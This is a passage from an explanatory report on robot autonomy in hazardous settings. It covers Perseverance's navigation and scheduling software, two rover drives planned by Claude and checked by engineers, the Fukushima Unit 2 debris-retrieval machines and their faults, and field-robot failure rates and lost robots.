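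Some faults take much longer than a night to diagnose. In 2023 and early 2024, several of Perseverance's steering motors stalled, and their brakes closed before the motors had slowed enough, which can damage both. Engineers allow each motor five such events in the whole mission, and one motor had three within 156 Martian days. The team stopped driving until it had found the cause, a circuit that controlled two brakes at once, and then changed nine software settings. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues) reports that these changes later caused a different motor fault, which needed a further correction.

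Operators can wait because a parked rover is nearly always safe. When wildfires closed JPL in January 2025, the team suspended operations for twelve days and then resumed them. The corridor robot in the earlier example could wait only 15 minutes.

### How Perseverance finds a path

Perseverance's navigation software, Enhanced AutoNav or ENav, chooses the path between waypoints. Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2022), in *MLNav*, describe how it works:

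1. Two cameras on the mast photograph the ground. From the differences between the two pictures, software calculates distances and builds a height map. ENav looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to Mars Daily.
2. The software generates a branching set of candidate paths across the map.
3. It estimates how long each path would take to reach the goal, adds a penalty for rough ground and sorts the paths.
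4. Starting at the top of the list, a second program, Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), checks whether the rover could follow each path safely.
5. The search ends once at least one path has passed and the number of checks has reached a set limit. The rover takes the best path that passed, then repeats the cycle as it drives. If no path passes, it stops.

ACE does not try to predict exactly where each wheel will rest. It calculates the lowest and highest position that each wheel could have and tests the worst cases, as *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) explains. From these it derives limits on the rover's tilt and on the clearance under its body. For a simplified vehicle with one front wheel and one rear wheel, a horizontal distance L apart, the steepest possible nose-up tilt is

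θ = arctan((highest front wheel − lowest rear wheel) / L).

Suppose L is 2 metres, the front wheel could rest anywhere from 30 to 65 centimetres above a reference level, and the rear wheel could rest anywhere from 0 to 5 centimetres above it. The worst-case tilt is 18 degrees, so a rover with a 16-degree limit rejects the path. With both wheels in the middle of their ranges, the tilt would be only about 13 degrees. Checking the worst case therefore rules out some usable paths along with the dangerous ones.

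The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the height map. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) reports that, in tests at JPL's outdoor yard, errors in the camera measurements occasionally put the true tilt or clearance outside the calculated range. Safety filters also depend on accurate measurements. This kind of height map also stores only one height for each spot on the ground, so it suits open desert but not a corridor with pipes hanging from the ceiling.

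ENav is therefore a geometric search with hand-written checks, not a learned controller. Engineers can find out why it rejected a path and change the number that caused the rejection.

### What "90% autonomous" includes

Perseverance has driven more than 90% of its distance autonomously, but this figure combines three ways of driving. Verma and colleagues give the distances up to September 2024, when the rover had covered about 30 kilometres:

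| What the rover did | Share of distance | Counted as autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped the ground and steered around obstacles | 75% | Yes |
| Mapped the ground and stopped at obstacles | Under 1% | Yes |
| Mapped the ground but followed the path from Earth regardless | 15% | Yes |
| Followed the path from Earth without mapping | 9% | No |

The rover chose its own way around an obstacle only in the first row. That row's share was still 75% in December 2025, after the rover had driven 42.3 kilometres.

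Perseverance has driven a much larger share of its distance autonomously than Curiosity, which landed in 2012 and had driven only about 6.4% of its distance that way when Daftry and colleagues wrote in 2022. Much of the difference comes from computing speed. Perseverance has a second computer that processes images while the wheels turn, so it can steer itself without losing time. It has averaged about 93 metres an hour when avoiding obstacles by itself and 82 when following a path sent from Earth. Planners therefore often choose the autonomous mode, which partly explains the high share.

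The same ability accounts for most of the rover's records. On 19 June 2025 it drove 411.7 metres in a day, 403 of them while avoiding obstacles by itself. People helped by starting the drive as soon as the motors were warm and planning it to keep the Sun out of the cameras. NASA (2026) announced in October that Perseverance had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. Its odometer reached 45.22 kilometres on 11 October, after five and a half years, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). The previous record holder, Opportunity, took almost 15 years to drive 45.16 kilometres.

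If a rover were equally likely to get permanently stuck on every kilometre, 45 kilometres without that happening would put the 95% upper bound on the probability at about 0.07 per kilometre. This is a much longer test than any competition offers, but it covers only one vehicle, which people guided away from ground they distrusted. It also excludes Spirit, an earlier rover that got permanently stuck. Perseverance averages less than 3 centimetres a second. At that speed, a robot on the wet floor in the earlier example would need about a millimetre to brake, so the Mars record is no evidence that a robot walking at 1 metre a second can stop in time.

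### Limits that were too tight, and ground that looked safe

Perseverance landed with a tilt limit of 16 degrees for self-steered driving. Engineers had based it on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. The limit allowed nearly all the driving on the crater floor for three years. In March 2024, the rover reached steeper and rockier ground. For two months it could not use ENav, its self-steering software, so people had to plan every drive by hand.

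The standard objection to cautious safety filters is that the robot will not move. JPL addressed this problem by loosening Perseverance's limits, using large numbers of simulated drives to check that overall performance would not suffer. The rover later climbed slopes of more than 20 degrees under its own navigation. Some of the changes needed new software, and the team could not test all of it in time because engineers had removed motors from the replica rover on Earth for wear tests. The team installed the software in August 2025 with the untested features switched off. An emergency team could also keep untested features off, though it would have hours, while JPL had more than a year.

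Other hazards, such as loose soil and the buried parts of rocks, do not show up on a height map. In autumn 2024 the rover started up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that looked much like ground it had crossed before. The soil was looser than expected, and drive after drive ended in a slip fault. Planners tried driving backwards and across the slope until the rover reached firmer ground where rocks showed through. At another site the wheels slipped by more than 94%, and the scientists gave up on their target. Two steering motors also stalled against what the team called "icebergs", firmly buried rocks with only a small part above the surface.

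Another program, visual odometry, had trouble on smooth, featureless ground. It measures the rover's movement, and so its slip, by tracking details from one picture to the next. It had succeeded 99.83% of the time up to December 2025, but 34 of its failures, 42% of the total, occurred on one 75-metre stretch with nothing distinctive to track. Per metre, that is roughly 400 times the failure rate on the rest of the 42-kilometre route, so the overall average would have been a very poor guide to performance on that stretch.

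After two drives had ended in faults there, planners switched off the usual response to failed measurements and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the ground was firm and, by its design specifications, the rover can free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. Operators of the corridor robot should be able to point to a similar margin elsewhere before relaxing a limit.

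The rover's position estimate also drifts over a long drive. Maimone and colleagues report that since February 2026 the rover has been able to correct this drift by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. The calculation runs on a fast commercial processor without protection against radiation, and at least 46 bits of its memory had become unreliable. Software now avoids the faulty memory, runs the calculation more than once and accepts the answer only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. In the first full use, one attempt failed and the next two matched. Repeating a calculation would be just as useful in a radioactive corridor. It catches random memory errors but would not catch an error in the map, because every run uses the same map.

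### Rescheduling the day's work

For more than two years after Perseverance landed, the ground team fixed the time of each activity in advance. On 5 October 2023, the mission started using the On Board Planner, which adjusts the schedule to what happens during operations (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). People still choose the activities and set their constraints, and the planner decides when each activity runs within those limits.

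The rover's planner reschedules after events such as the rover waking up, an activity failing, or an activity ending earlier or later than planned by more than a set amount (JPL slides, 2025). To save computing time, it never goes back to move an activity it has already placed. Suppose it first places an hour of photography at noon, though any time that afternoon would do. If it then comes to a measurement that has to run between noon and one, it leaves the measurement out instead of moving the photography. The ground team therefore has to know the order in which the planner considers activities.

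The planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). Chien and colleagues, who work on such systems, report a significant reduction in idle time. The reported gain is in productivity, not safety. The software is a scheduler that works within written constraints, although both articles call it artificial intelligence.

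Something similar could help in the corridor. If the robot took ten minutes longer than planned to walk in, a scheduler could drop a second set of photographs and keep the battery reserve for the way out. The operators would have to mark the reserve as untouchable and the photographs as optional before the robot went in.

### Two drives planned by a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes proposed by Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic. The models received the same orbital images and slope data that human planners use. They identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Buntz reports that they wrote the waypoints in the command language that human drivers use.

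Engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Geo News' *NASA's perseverance rover completed first-ever AI-planned drive on Mars* reports that one minor adjustment followed, but JPL's own account does not mention it. JPL says the check was meant to make sure that the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software. It was not a survey of the ground, and a simulation cannot add a rock that is missing from the orbital pictures, which show details of about 25 centimetres at best.

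The rover dealt with such rocks itself. JPL's reconstruction of the second drive shows its software comparing several possible paths just ahead of the wheels. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* also notes that AutoNav gave the rover some freedom to depart from its commands. The language models never controlled a motor, and the route planning was at about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because people had to approve the route.

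Planning a route in advance is a sensible use for a model whose behaviour is hard to predict. A bad waypoint had to get past the engineers, the simulation and the onboard checks before it could do any harm, and there was no rush. The corridor robot could use a model in the same way, to suggest a route from old plant drawings before the robot goes in. The December drives provide no evidence for letting the model control the robot's legs or gripper.

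Two drives are too few to establish how reliable the planning is. Both succeeded, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. The engineers estimate that the method halves the time needed to plan a route, but two drives without matched human plans for comparison are not enough to confirm this. A drive would also count as a success if the onboard checks had prevented a planning mistake, so a proper test would also record how often engineers or the rover had to correct the route.

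### Faults and arm work still go back to Earth

Rovers are best at routine driving. Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, a roadmap from a workshop on future missions, that recovery from trouble still depends heavily on people. When Opportunity sank into a sand ripple in 2005, engineers needed 39 Martian days of analysis and planning to get it out. Models of how wheels interact with soil could in principle guide an automatic escape, but they often fail on ground that nobody has characterised.

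The arm has much less autonomy than the wheels. Engineers on Earth use detailed models to check that each arm movement will not hit the rover or the ground. Force limits stop the arm if something unexpected happens, but they can also be too strict. In December 2021 the arm halted while unfolding because a sideways force was 1 newton over the limit. The team raised the limit, but similar faults returned in 2024, when the rover was probably tilted and cold. The team then replaced the general limit with one calculated for that posture, still within what the arm's structure can bear.

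Planners also distinguish between risks to the hardware and risks of a fault that only stops work. In July 2025, the scientists wanted to grind a patch on a rock so small that it was likely to turn under the tool. Engineers decided that this could interrupt the work but not damage the rover, and went ahead. The rock did slide, and a force limit ended the operation, but the patch was already deep enough to study. When a tool slips, recovery often takes a day or more. The same distinction would be useful at the corridor valve, but planners could not accept an interruption as readily there, since a stop halfway through a turn may itself be dangerous.

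Ono and colleagues conclude that future robots must learn on site. Today's rovers run on models and settings that people prepare in advance, which will not be enough for a first visit to a distant moon, where help from Earth may come too late. The argument for the need is persuasive, but it does not show that such learning would be safe, and they describe doing it reliably as a major challenge. Help is much closer to a reactor corridor than to a moon of Neptune, so an emergency team can often stop and get help where a distant spacecraft could not.

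### Learned judgement of terrain

A more modest use of learning leaves the hand-written checks in place. ACE takes up most of ENav's computing time, and if the only safe path is near the bottom of the list, ENav has to check almost every path above it first. Daftry and colleagues trained a neural network to predict ACE's results for the whole height map at once, for eight directions of travel. MLNav, their version of ENav, uses these predictions to sort the paths. The rover still takes a path only if it passes ACE's check, so a poor prediction can waste time or lead to a worse route but cannot make the rover take a path that ACE rejects.

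In simulation on difficult ground, the average number of checks fell from 377 to 283, and the share of drives that reached their goal rose from 69.9% to 72.5%. On easy ground, that share fell from 100% to 99.5%. In tests on real terrain recorded by Perseverance, also run on computers on Earth, the number of checks fell tenfold, although the network had trained only on artificial terrain.

Because the network learned from ACE, it has no information about the ground that ACE lacks. It would have approved the loose slope of 2024, as the geometric check did. Ono and colleagues call for a different kind of model, one that learns to predict how much the wheels will slip and sink from both camera images and the rover's movement. They write that early work looks promising but that no robust version is ready to fly.

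If such a model becomes available, it should be able to reject a path that the geometric check has passed, but never to approve one that the check has rejected. Then even a bad model could not increase the number of dangerous paths that get through. Suppose the geometric check wrongly passes 2% of dangerous paths and the learned model wrongly passes 20%. If a path must pass both, at most 2% of dangerous paths get through, or 0.4% if the errors are independent.

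Letting either check reject a path means that more safe paths are refused. If the two checks wrongly reject 10% and 15% of safe paths, together they reject between 15% and 25%. Perseverance can stop and wait for new instructions when no path is left, but the robot in the corridor could be left standing in a high dose rate if the learned model vetoed every patch of wet steel. The model should therefore be allowed to lower the speed limit first, and to forbid the path only if slowing down is not enough.

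## Operating records from nuclear sites

Human operators have kept most of the control over robots at nuclear sites, even though help is far closer than on Mars and signals reach the robots almost at once. A well-documented case is the removal of melted fuel from Unit 2 of Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant where three reactors melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. TEPCO, the plant's owner, has used two machines for this since 2024, and neither relies on a learned controller. The work provides good evidence about hold points and ways back because several things went wrong and TEPCO published what it did next.

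### Melted fuel in stages

Both machines enter through an old opening in the wall of the containment vessel, the sealed structure around the reactor. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024), one of a series of status reports with that title, describes how each machine sits in a metal enclosure outside the wall, separated from the inside of the vessel by a valve. While the valve is open, the enclosure forms part of the barrier that keeps contamination in. Operators can shut the valve once the machine has withdrawn.

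Earlier robots had surveyed the inside of the damaged reactors. The retrieval itself then went through these stages:

| Stage | Aim | Hold point | Way back | Lesson for later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the route, from 2023 | Clear the hole in the wall | Isolation rooms in place before the hatch opens | Rooms contain the gas if work stops | Deposits and cables need different tools |
| Rehearsal of the telescopic device, 2024 | Pick a granule out of gravel | Regulator's approval of the plan | Repair in the workshop | The tongs can grip a small fragment |
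| First entry, August to November 2024 | Take less than 3 grams | Check before the valve opens, then a dose limit on the sample | Withdraw and shut the valve | Check the pipes, and test cameras under radiation |
| Second entry, April 2025 | Sample a second spot | Extra training on pipes and cameras | Return to the first spot | The corrected procedure works |
| Rehearsal of the arm, 2021 to 2026 | Reach, cut, change tools and withdraw | All tests complete before delivery | Repair at the test site | Connectors leak and cameras fall short of their ratings |
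| Entry of the arm, from October 2026 | Clear a path, map the inside, take a few grams | Function check with the valve shut | Withdraw, or cut off the tip | Planned: a map for designing larger machines |

### Five pipes in the wrong order

The first machine was a telescopic device with tongs hanging from its tip. Workers pushed it forward with five pipes, which they had to connect in a set order. TEPCO's *Installation status of push pipes* (2024) records that a final check on 22 August 2024 found the first pipe in fourth place. The device had stopped just short of the valve, so the containment was still closed. TEPCO ended the day's work about an hour after it had begun.

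Jiji Press' *デブリ取り出し、来週にも再開 パイプ並び順、一度も確認せず* (2024) reports that a contractor's workers were supposed to carry all five pipes into the building together and connect them. They took in only four because of the high radiation, and they connected those in the wrong order. Somebody brought the fifth in later. TEPCO did not check the order for about a month, and learned of the change of plan only when it investigated the halt.

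The last hold point caught the error, but the pipe-fitting step had no end check, so the error went unnoticed through every later preparation. TEPCO then reviewed the whole procedure and the workers' training before it let anyone rearrange the pipes, according to *Completion of the correction of the order of push pipes* (2024). It also decided that work should stop for a check whenever workers cannot follow the plan. The same rule would suit the corridor robot, whose operators will be tempted to improvise when a dose reading is higher than expected.

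No safety filter or failure detector on the device would have caught this mistake. People made it while doing a manual job in a place where they could not stay long.

### Two failed cameras and two small samples

The device passed the valve on 10 September. By 19 September, TEPCO was investigating a loss of pictures from two of the device's four cameras, including the one aimed at the tongs. After the device returned to its enclosure, the team decided to replace both cameras through a side hatch.

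The workers first practised on a full-size copy of the enclosure, wearing cotton gloves under three layers of rubber ones. They then set up a temporary room beside the real enclosure's hatch, with fans that drew air from the room into the enclosure to keep contamination from drifting out. They started the replacement on 16 October, and retrieval resumed on 28 October. This recovery depended on people being able to reach the parked machine, which the team in the earlier corridor example could not do.

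Gripping one fragment took from 9:57 to 12:33 on 30 October, or 2 hours and 36 minutes, by the times in TEPCO's *Recommencement of the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024). The operators then had to show that the sample was weak enough to handle. World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris sample extracted from Fukushima Daiichi reactor* gives the limit as 24 millisieverts an hour at a distance of 20 centimetres. A worker that close would receive more in one hour than the 20 millisieverts that international guidance recommends as a yearly average for radiation workers. Dose from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so at 1 metre the limit corresponds to

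24 × (0.2 / 1)² ≈ 1 millisievert an hour.

The sample passed on 6 November and left the enclosure the next day. A numerical limit like this makes a good hold point because an instrument can check it and it leaves little room for argument. Fox News had reported before the start that the mission would last two weeks, but it took eleven weeks, counted from the first attempt in August.

The Independent reports that for the second attempt, TEPCO fitted a new camera, steadied the tip and gave the workers intensive training on the two problems that had caused the delays. If obstructions kept the device from the new spot, it could return to the old one. The sample, taken in April 2025, weighed 0.187 grams. *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*, a Jiji Press report, gives the total from both attempts as about 0.9 grams, so the first sample must have weighed roughly 0.7 grams.

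The samples are useful despite their size. METI's *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (2025), a sheet from Japan's industry ministry, notes that the first sample contained many voids, which make it prone to breaking up. A gripper that squeezes too hard could crumble such material, so designers now have a reason to limit grip force.

### Rehearsing the 22-metre arm

The second machine is a 22-metre arm that weighs 4.6 tonnes and has 18 axes of movement. IRID, a Japanese research body for decommissioning, reports in *福島第一原子力発電所２号機原子炉格納容器内部詳細調査におけるアクセス・調査装置ロボットアームの研究開発完了と福島第一原子力発電所への移送について* (2026) that it had the arm built in Britain from autumn 2018, using technology from the maintenance of fusion reactors. The arm reached Japan in July 2021 and spent almost five years in tests and repairs before it went to the plant in April 2026.

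The entrance adds to the difficulty because it leaves the arm only 10 to 20 millimetres of clearance. An error of a tenth of a degree at one joint shifts a point 6 metres further along the arm by about 10 millimetres, enough to use up a 10-millimetre clearance. The team therefore measured how far the arm sags and practised the passage on a full-size copy.

TEPCO found other faults during the rehearsals. It had the cameras irradiated because of the failures on the telescopic device, and they were less resistant to radiation than their manufacturer had specified. The replacements met their specification, but the specified dose was below the dose planned for the job, so operators will have to change cameras during the work. According to TEPCO's December 2025 status report, operators can bring the arm back even if every camera on it fails, using the control program and a virtual model. When testers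 sprayed water into the enclosure to imitate condensation, water entered a connector and communications failed. The testers sealed the connector and repeated the test, according to TEPCO's April 2026 report.

TEPCO's July 2026 report describes a fault that appeared only after the arm had arrived on site. During a check of every joint with the containment valve shut, one brake did not release. A permanent magnet holds each brake closed, and switching on the power cancels the magnet's pull so that a spring can open the brake. This design sensibly keeps the arm in place during a power cut, but a brake that stays closed when the power is on can leave the arm bent in a position from which it cannot fold. Technicians had replaced the joint drives during maintenance, and the component that failed had passed its tests afterwards. TEPCO concluded that the motor needed replacing.

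Work inside the vessel began on 2 October 2026. Iwaki Minpo's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* reports four earlier postponements. On the first day, operators opened the valve, moved the arm in about 1.2 metres, washed away deposits with high-pressure water and shut the valve about three hours later, according to Jiji Press's *福島第１原発２号機を調査＝ロボットアーム、格納容器内に*. They expect to spend three to four months clearing obstacles and surveying, and to take a few grams of debris in 2027.

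Four of the five faults described here (the wrong pipes, the weak cameras on the arm, the wet connector and the stuck brake) were found while the containment was closed. The fifth, the failure of the cameras on the telescopic device, happened after the device had passed the valve. TEPCO chose which faults to publish, and others may have gone unreported, but the pattern supports checking everything again just before the first step that cannot be reversed. Parts of the arm also deteriorated with age during the wait, and by December 2025 technicians had replaced them, before the arm had done any work.

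### What the operators command

Operators run movement programs rather than steering the arm joint by joint. Engineers wrote these programs and tested them on full-size copies of the entrance and other structures. An operator advances each program with a mouse while watching the joint angles, the speed, the camera images and a virtual model of the surroundings. This is about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since the machine carries out a movement that a person has approved. An operator directly controls a pair of smaller arms inside the enclosure to change tools and cameras. The telescopic device was more primitive, as workers on site had to adjust its position by hand.

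A tested program is easy to check because it repeats the same path every time, but it assumes the surroundings match the copy, and nobody has a full map of the inside of Unit 2. TEPCO therefore has the arm cut away rails and conduits with a jet of water and abrasive grit, then scan the space in three dimensions, before it takes samples. The measurements go into the virtual model that operators use to check later movements. A team with a learned controller could follow the same order, using the first entry to measure how much the site differs from the training conditions.

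Other limits protect the arm itself. Software records the current drawn by each motor, so that operators can withdraw the arm when a joint becomes harder to move, before it seizes. If the arm stays inside between shifts, they leave it straight so that it is easier to pull out. TEPCO also plans longer working days to reduce the dose to the electronics. For example, a 40-hour job takes eight days at 5 hours a day, but four days at 10 hours a day. If the arm stays inside overnight, the longer shifts roughly halve its time under radiation. However, they also tire the operators more or require more of them.

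If these precautions fail, TEPCO has more drastic measures. If the arm's motor seized, the company would cut off the tip of the arm, which would end the investigation. If the arm could not be recovered, it would consider cutting the arm away and removing the rest, which it warns would take a long time. Few of the research systems described earlier include a plan for cutting up the robot, but a machine that could block the only prepared entrance needs one, especially at a site where other robots have been lost.

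### From a gram to 880 tonnes

Japan Today (2026) reports that about 880 tonnes of debris remain at the plant and that large-scale removal will not start before 2037. The two samples amount to about a billionth of that mass. The government and TEPCO aim to finish decommissioning by 2051, according to The Japan News' *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed* (2026). Removing 880 tonnes in the 14 years between those dates would mean averaging about 63 tonnes a year, or 170 kilograms a day. Experts quoted in 2024 in ABC News' *A robot retrieves the first melted fuel from Fukushima nuclear reactor* considered the official timetable overly optimistic.

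Better control of the same tongs would do little to close this gap. Larger tools and wider openings matter more, and choosing them requires surveys. In March 2026, TEPCO flew small drones inside the containment of Unit 3, where it plans to begin the large-scale work. Kommersant's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026) reports that 21 flights supplied the pictures for a three-dimensional map. The map showed a hole up to 3 metres wide in the bottom of the reactor vessel, through which TEPCO hopes to remove debris. Cheap, replaceable drones were a reasonable choice for a first look, but they cannot test whether the edges of the hole would bear a load.

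Remote work is easier when people know exactly what they are handling. Since June 2026, operators at Fukushima have been using remote-controlled cranes to lift undamaged fuel assemblies out of Unit 2's storage pool. In *Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly* (2026), a worker attributes the smooth progress to repeated practice on dummy assemblies of almost the same shape and weight. Workers cannot rehearse as accurately for removing debris that has melted through a reactor, because nobody can make an equally faithful dummy of it.

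### Sellafield and other British work

In the 2017 Robohub interview, Stolkin put Britain's old nuclear waste at 4.9 million tonnes and said the clean-up could take over 100 years and cost up to £220 billion. He found surprisingly few robots in the industry, just a small number of vehicles at Fukushima and a few custom-built arms that people steered by joystick. Some buildings had been sealed for decades, and the objects inside varied enormously, so factory-style programs that repeat one motion were of little use.

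Later British trials and experiments have automated parts of the job while a person still directs the tool. The table compares them with the machines at Fukushima:

| System | Automatic | Learned | Commanded by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescopic device, Fukushima | Little or nothing | Nothing | Positioning and gripping |
| 22-metre arm, Fukushima | Movement along tested paths | Nothing | Start and progress of each movement |
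| Tool-changing arms, Fukushima | Little or nothing | Nothing | All movements |
| Spot taking swabs, Sellafield trial | Balance, and translation of hand movements into arm commands | Possibly part of the walking | Movement of the arm |
| Arm taking swabs, Bristol–Genoa experiment | Contact force and a boundary | Nothing | Path across the surface |

The entry for Spot's walking is uncertain. The manufacturer uses reinforcement learning to improve how the robot walks, but the trial may have used an older controller. Any learned part was below the level at which the operator gave commands, which seems a good place for it on a flat, accessible floor, where a stumble is unlikely to damage anything but the robot.

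When Stolkin spoke, learned control of the tool itself was still confined to the laboratory. His group in Birmingham had robots that grasped objects resembling nuclear waste without human help, and neural networks that reconstructed a room in three dimensions while labelling concrete, metal, wood and fabric. He wanted to combine such abilities with human control. He described a French example in which a person moved an arm towards an object while software turned the gripper to fit it and moved a second arm to keep the camera's view clear. Robot arms have started to sort waste in gloveboxes, either by copying the hand movements of an operator outside or by following a program. A similar arrangement could help there, because the person would still choose the object. For cutting, which Stolkin listed among the tasks that decommissioning robots must master, software could hold the tool's distance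 and speed while a person approved the line of the cut.

### The case for keeping a person in control

Nuclear work favours direct control partly because a torn seal or a broken container can spread contamination that workers then have to clean up. Access routes are also hard to replace. TEPCO had to fit isolation rooms, open a hatch and clear out deposits before it could use the hole into Unit 2, and a jammed arm would waste that effort.

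Finally, slow work is usually acceptable. TEPCO recorded no significant change in containment temperature during the first retrieval, and the debris had been there for 13 years, so a pause of several weeks to replace a camera was tolerable. Such a pause would not be tolerable in a building where a leaking valve has to be closed within the hour, so the habits of decommissioning crews will not always suit emergency teams.

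The opposing case begins with the limits of human operators. The experiments described earlier had average run times under seven minutes, while gripping one fragment at Fukushima took over two and a half hours. Operators tire, and they need a long time to learn the skill. If the British clean-up lasts a century, it will need at least three generations of operators, assuming careers of about 35 years. A daily quota of 170 kilograms of debris would also give operators less time to consider each movement.

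Direct control still exposes some workers to radiation. At Fukushima, workers connected the pipes and changed the cameras in high-dose areas, and the pressure to leave quickly contributed to the first halt. The stronger argument for more autonomy may therefore concern this setup work, which gets less attention than the debris. Stolkin bases the case for robots on reducing waste and reaching places where gamma radiation would harm even a person in a suit, not on measured doses. A fairer test would subtract the dose workers received while installing and repairing the robot from the dose they avoided.

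Both sides are partly right. The arm at Unit 2 suggests a workable compromise for places that change slowly, in which people decide what happens next and the machine repeats movements that engineers have already tested. How widely this compromise can be used depends on how much of the work is repeatable.

### A plan for AI-controlled robots

Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, relays a report in the newspaper Nikkei that the Japanese government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium by the end of 2026 to discuss robots that AI would control autonomously at Fukushima Daiichi. Startups, manufacturers and universities are expected to join. Candidates for development include drones that survey buildings, robots that collect data, and arms that cut pipes and carry them away. The industry ministry intends to set aside about 400 billion yen in related funding.

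This is a plan to discuss and develop such robots, so it offers no evidence yet of how well they would work. But the proposed uses are sensible places to start. Much of the work would be surveying and clearing areas that people cannot enter, before anyone installs the large retrieval machines. Surveying should come first, because a robot can retake a poor picture but cannot undo a cut through the wrong pipe.

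The retrieval at Unit 2 gives the consortium no evidence of how a learned controller would behave, because none has been in control there. Training one also requires examples, and Stolkin said in 2017 that it was very unclear how to generate enough of them for complex real environments. Two successful grips add almost nothing. The arm's six months of pictures and measurements could help more, but they will come from Unit 2, and the large-scale work starts in Unit 3.

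Engineers could begin cautiously by having a learned controller propose each movement during ordinary remote work while a person continues to command the arm. They could then compare the proposals with what the operator did, at no risk to the containment. As with test runs, even several hundred harmless proposals in a row would set only a loose upper limit on the chance of a harmful one later. The comparison would also miss errors that build up, because the camera's next view depends on the operator's movement rather than the controller's. It could expose a bad controller, but a promising one would still have to perform well on movements that the operator can undo, such as aiming a camera, before it was given a cutting tool.

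## Robots that were lost or stuck

Before TEPCO's arm entered Fukushima Daiichi, several other robots had gone in and never come out. Most breakdowns are less serious, but surveys show that field robots break down often.

### How often field robots fail

Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, combined ten studies of ground robots covering 15 models in search-and-rescue or military use. One study followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and another covered the search at the World Trade Center. The mean time between failures in the field was 6 to 20 hours, according to Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*. If failures occur at a constant rate with a mean time M between them, the chance of working for t hours without one is

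e^(−t/M).

For a two-hour mission in the corridor, this gives between 72% and 90%.

People could repair the robot after most of these failures, so it was not lost. The 13 robots averaged 8 hours between failures and were available less than half the time. If availability counts only working time and repair time, the average repair took more than 8 hours. Nobody can repair a robot in the corridor, so many of the same failures would end the mission there.

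Among the field robots in that group, the platform caused 42% of failures and the control system 29%. Other studies ranked the causes differently. In one, effectors (the parts that move a robot or handle objects) caused half the failures, and in another the control system caused 54%. Short radio range and too little bandwidth for video were also common problems.

The fault log of Autosub3, a British underwater vehicle, includes human errors as well as physical failures. In *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, Brito and Griffiths (2009) analysed 67 faults over about 2,180 kilometres. Mechanical problems were the most common cause, at 30%, followed by faults in the acoustic link. Human error caused 10%. For the previous vehicle, Autosub2, human error caused 22% of 50 faults over a similar distance, so the number of human errors fell from 11 to about 7. Brito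 and Griffiths attribute this to better working practices. Autosub3 had more faults in total, but its team was deliberately putting it through severe trials.

### Cables that rescue and trap robots

A cable can carry power and commands where radio fails, and it can be used to pull a robot out. Dante II, an eight-legged robot from Carnegie Mellon University, relied on one in 1994 when it walked into the crater of Mount Spurr, a volcano in Alaska. The cable also supported part of the robot's weight on the steep crater wall. After several days of measurements, Dante II tipped over while climbing out and could not right itself. Its operators had expected the slope to hold it. A stricter limit on slope and tilt might have stopped the robot before it fell.

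A helicopter tried to lift the robot out of the crater by its cable, but the cable broke and the robot fell back in. People then had to go into the crater to attach a sling, although they had sent the robot so that nobody would have to enter.

Quince, a tracked Japanese rescue robot, began work in the Fukushima Daiichi reactor buildings in June 2011. Its developers gave it a communication cable because thick concrete walls block radio. In October, on its way back from the upper floors of Unit 2, the cable failed and the robot stopped on the third floor, where its operators had to leave it. The mission plan relied on the link lasting as long as the robot. Limiting how far the cable could run round corners and stairs might have helped, and so might an onboard program for retracing the route without commands.

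Corners matter because friction multiplies the force needed to pull a cable round them. If the tension on one side of a corner is T₀, the tension needed on the other side is

T = T₀e^(μθ),

where μ is the friction coefficient and θ the angle of the turn in radians. With μ at 0.3, each right-angled corner multiplies the force by 1.6, and four corners multiply it by 6.6. Suppose a jammed 30-kilogram robot takes 150 newtons to drag across concrete. People pulling from beyond four corners would need almost 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100-kilogram load, which could snap a thin communication cable. A reel on the robot avoids the drag on the way in, since the robot lays the cable down behind it, but on the way back it has to wind in the slack without running over it.

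A cable also did not help the robot that TEPCO sent into the containment vessel of Unit 2 in February 2017. The robot had to crawl along a rail to the space under the reactor, but deposits on the rail jammed one of its tracks, and the operators cut the cable and left the robot inside. A week earlier, they had sent in another machine to clear the rail but withdrew it when radiation began to affect its camera, with only part of the route clean. The missing bound was a requirement that the rail be clear before the robot entered.

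A cable seems reasonable for a straight corridor but not for a stairwell. The corridor robot could also have a release at its own end, to drop the cable if it catches. This helps only if the robot can walk out alone, and the next robot could trip over the cable left on the floor.

### Ground that looked safe

Spirit, one of the two rovers NASA landed on Mars in 2004, broke through a thin crust into loose soil in the spring of 2009. The crust had looked firm enough to drive on. Tighter limits on wheel slip and sinkage might have stopped the rover sooner, though this kind of crust gives little warning before it breaks.

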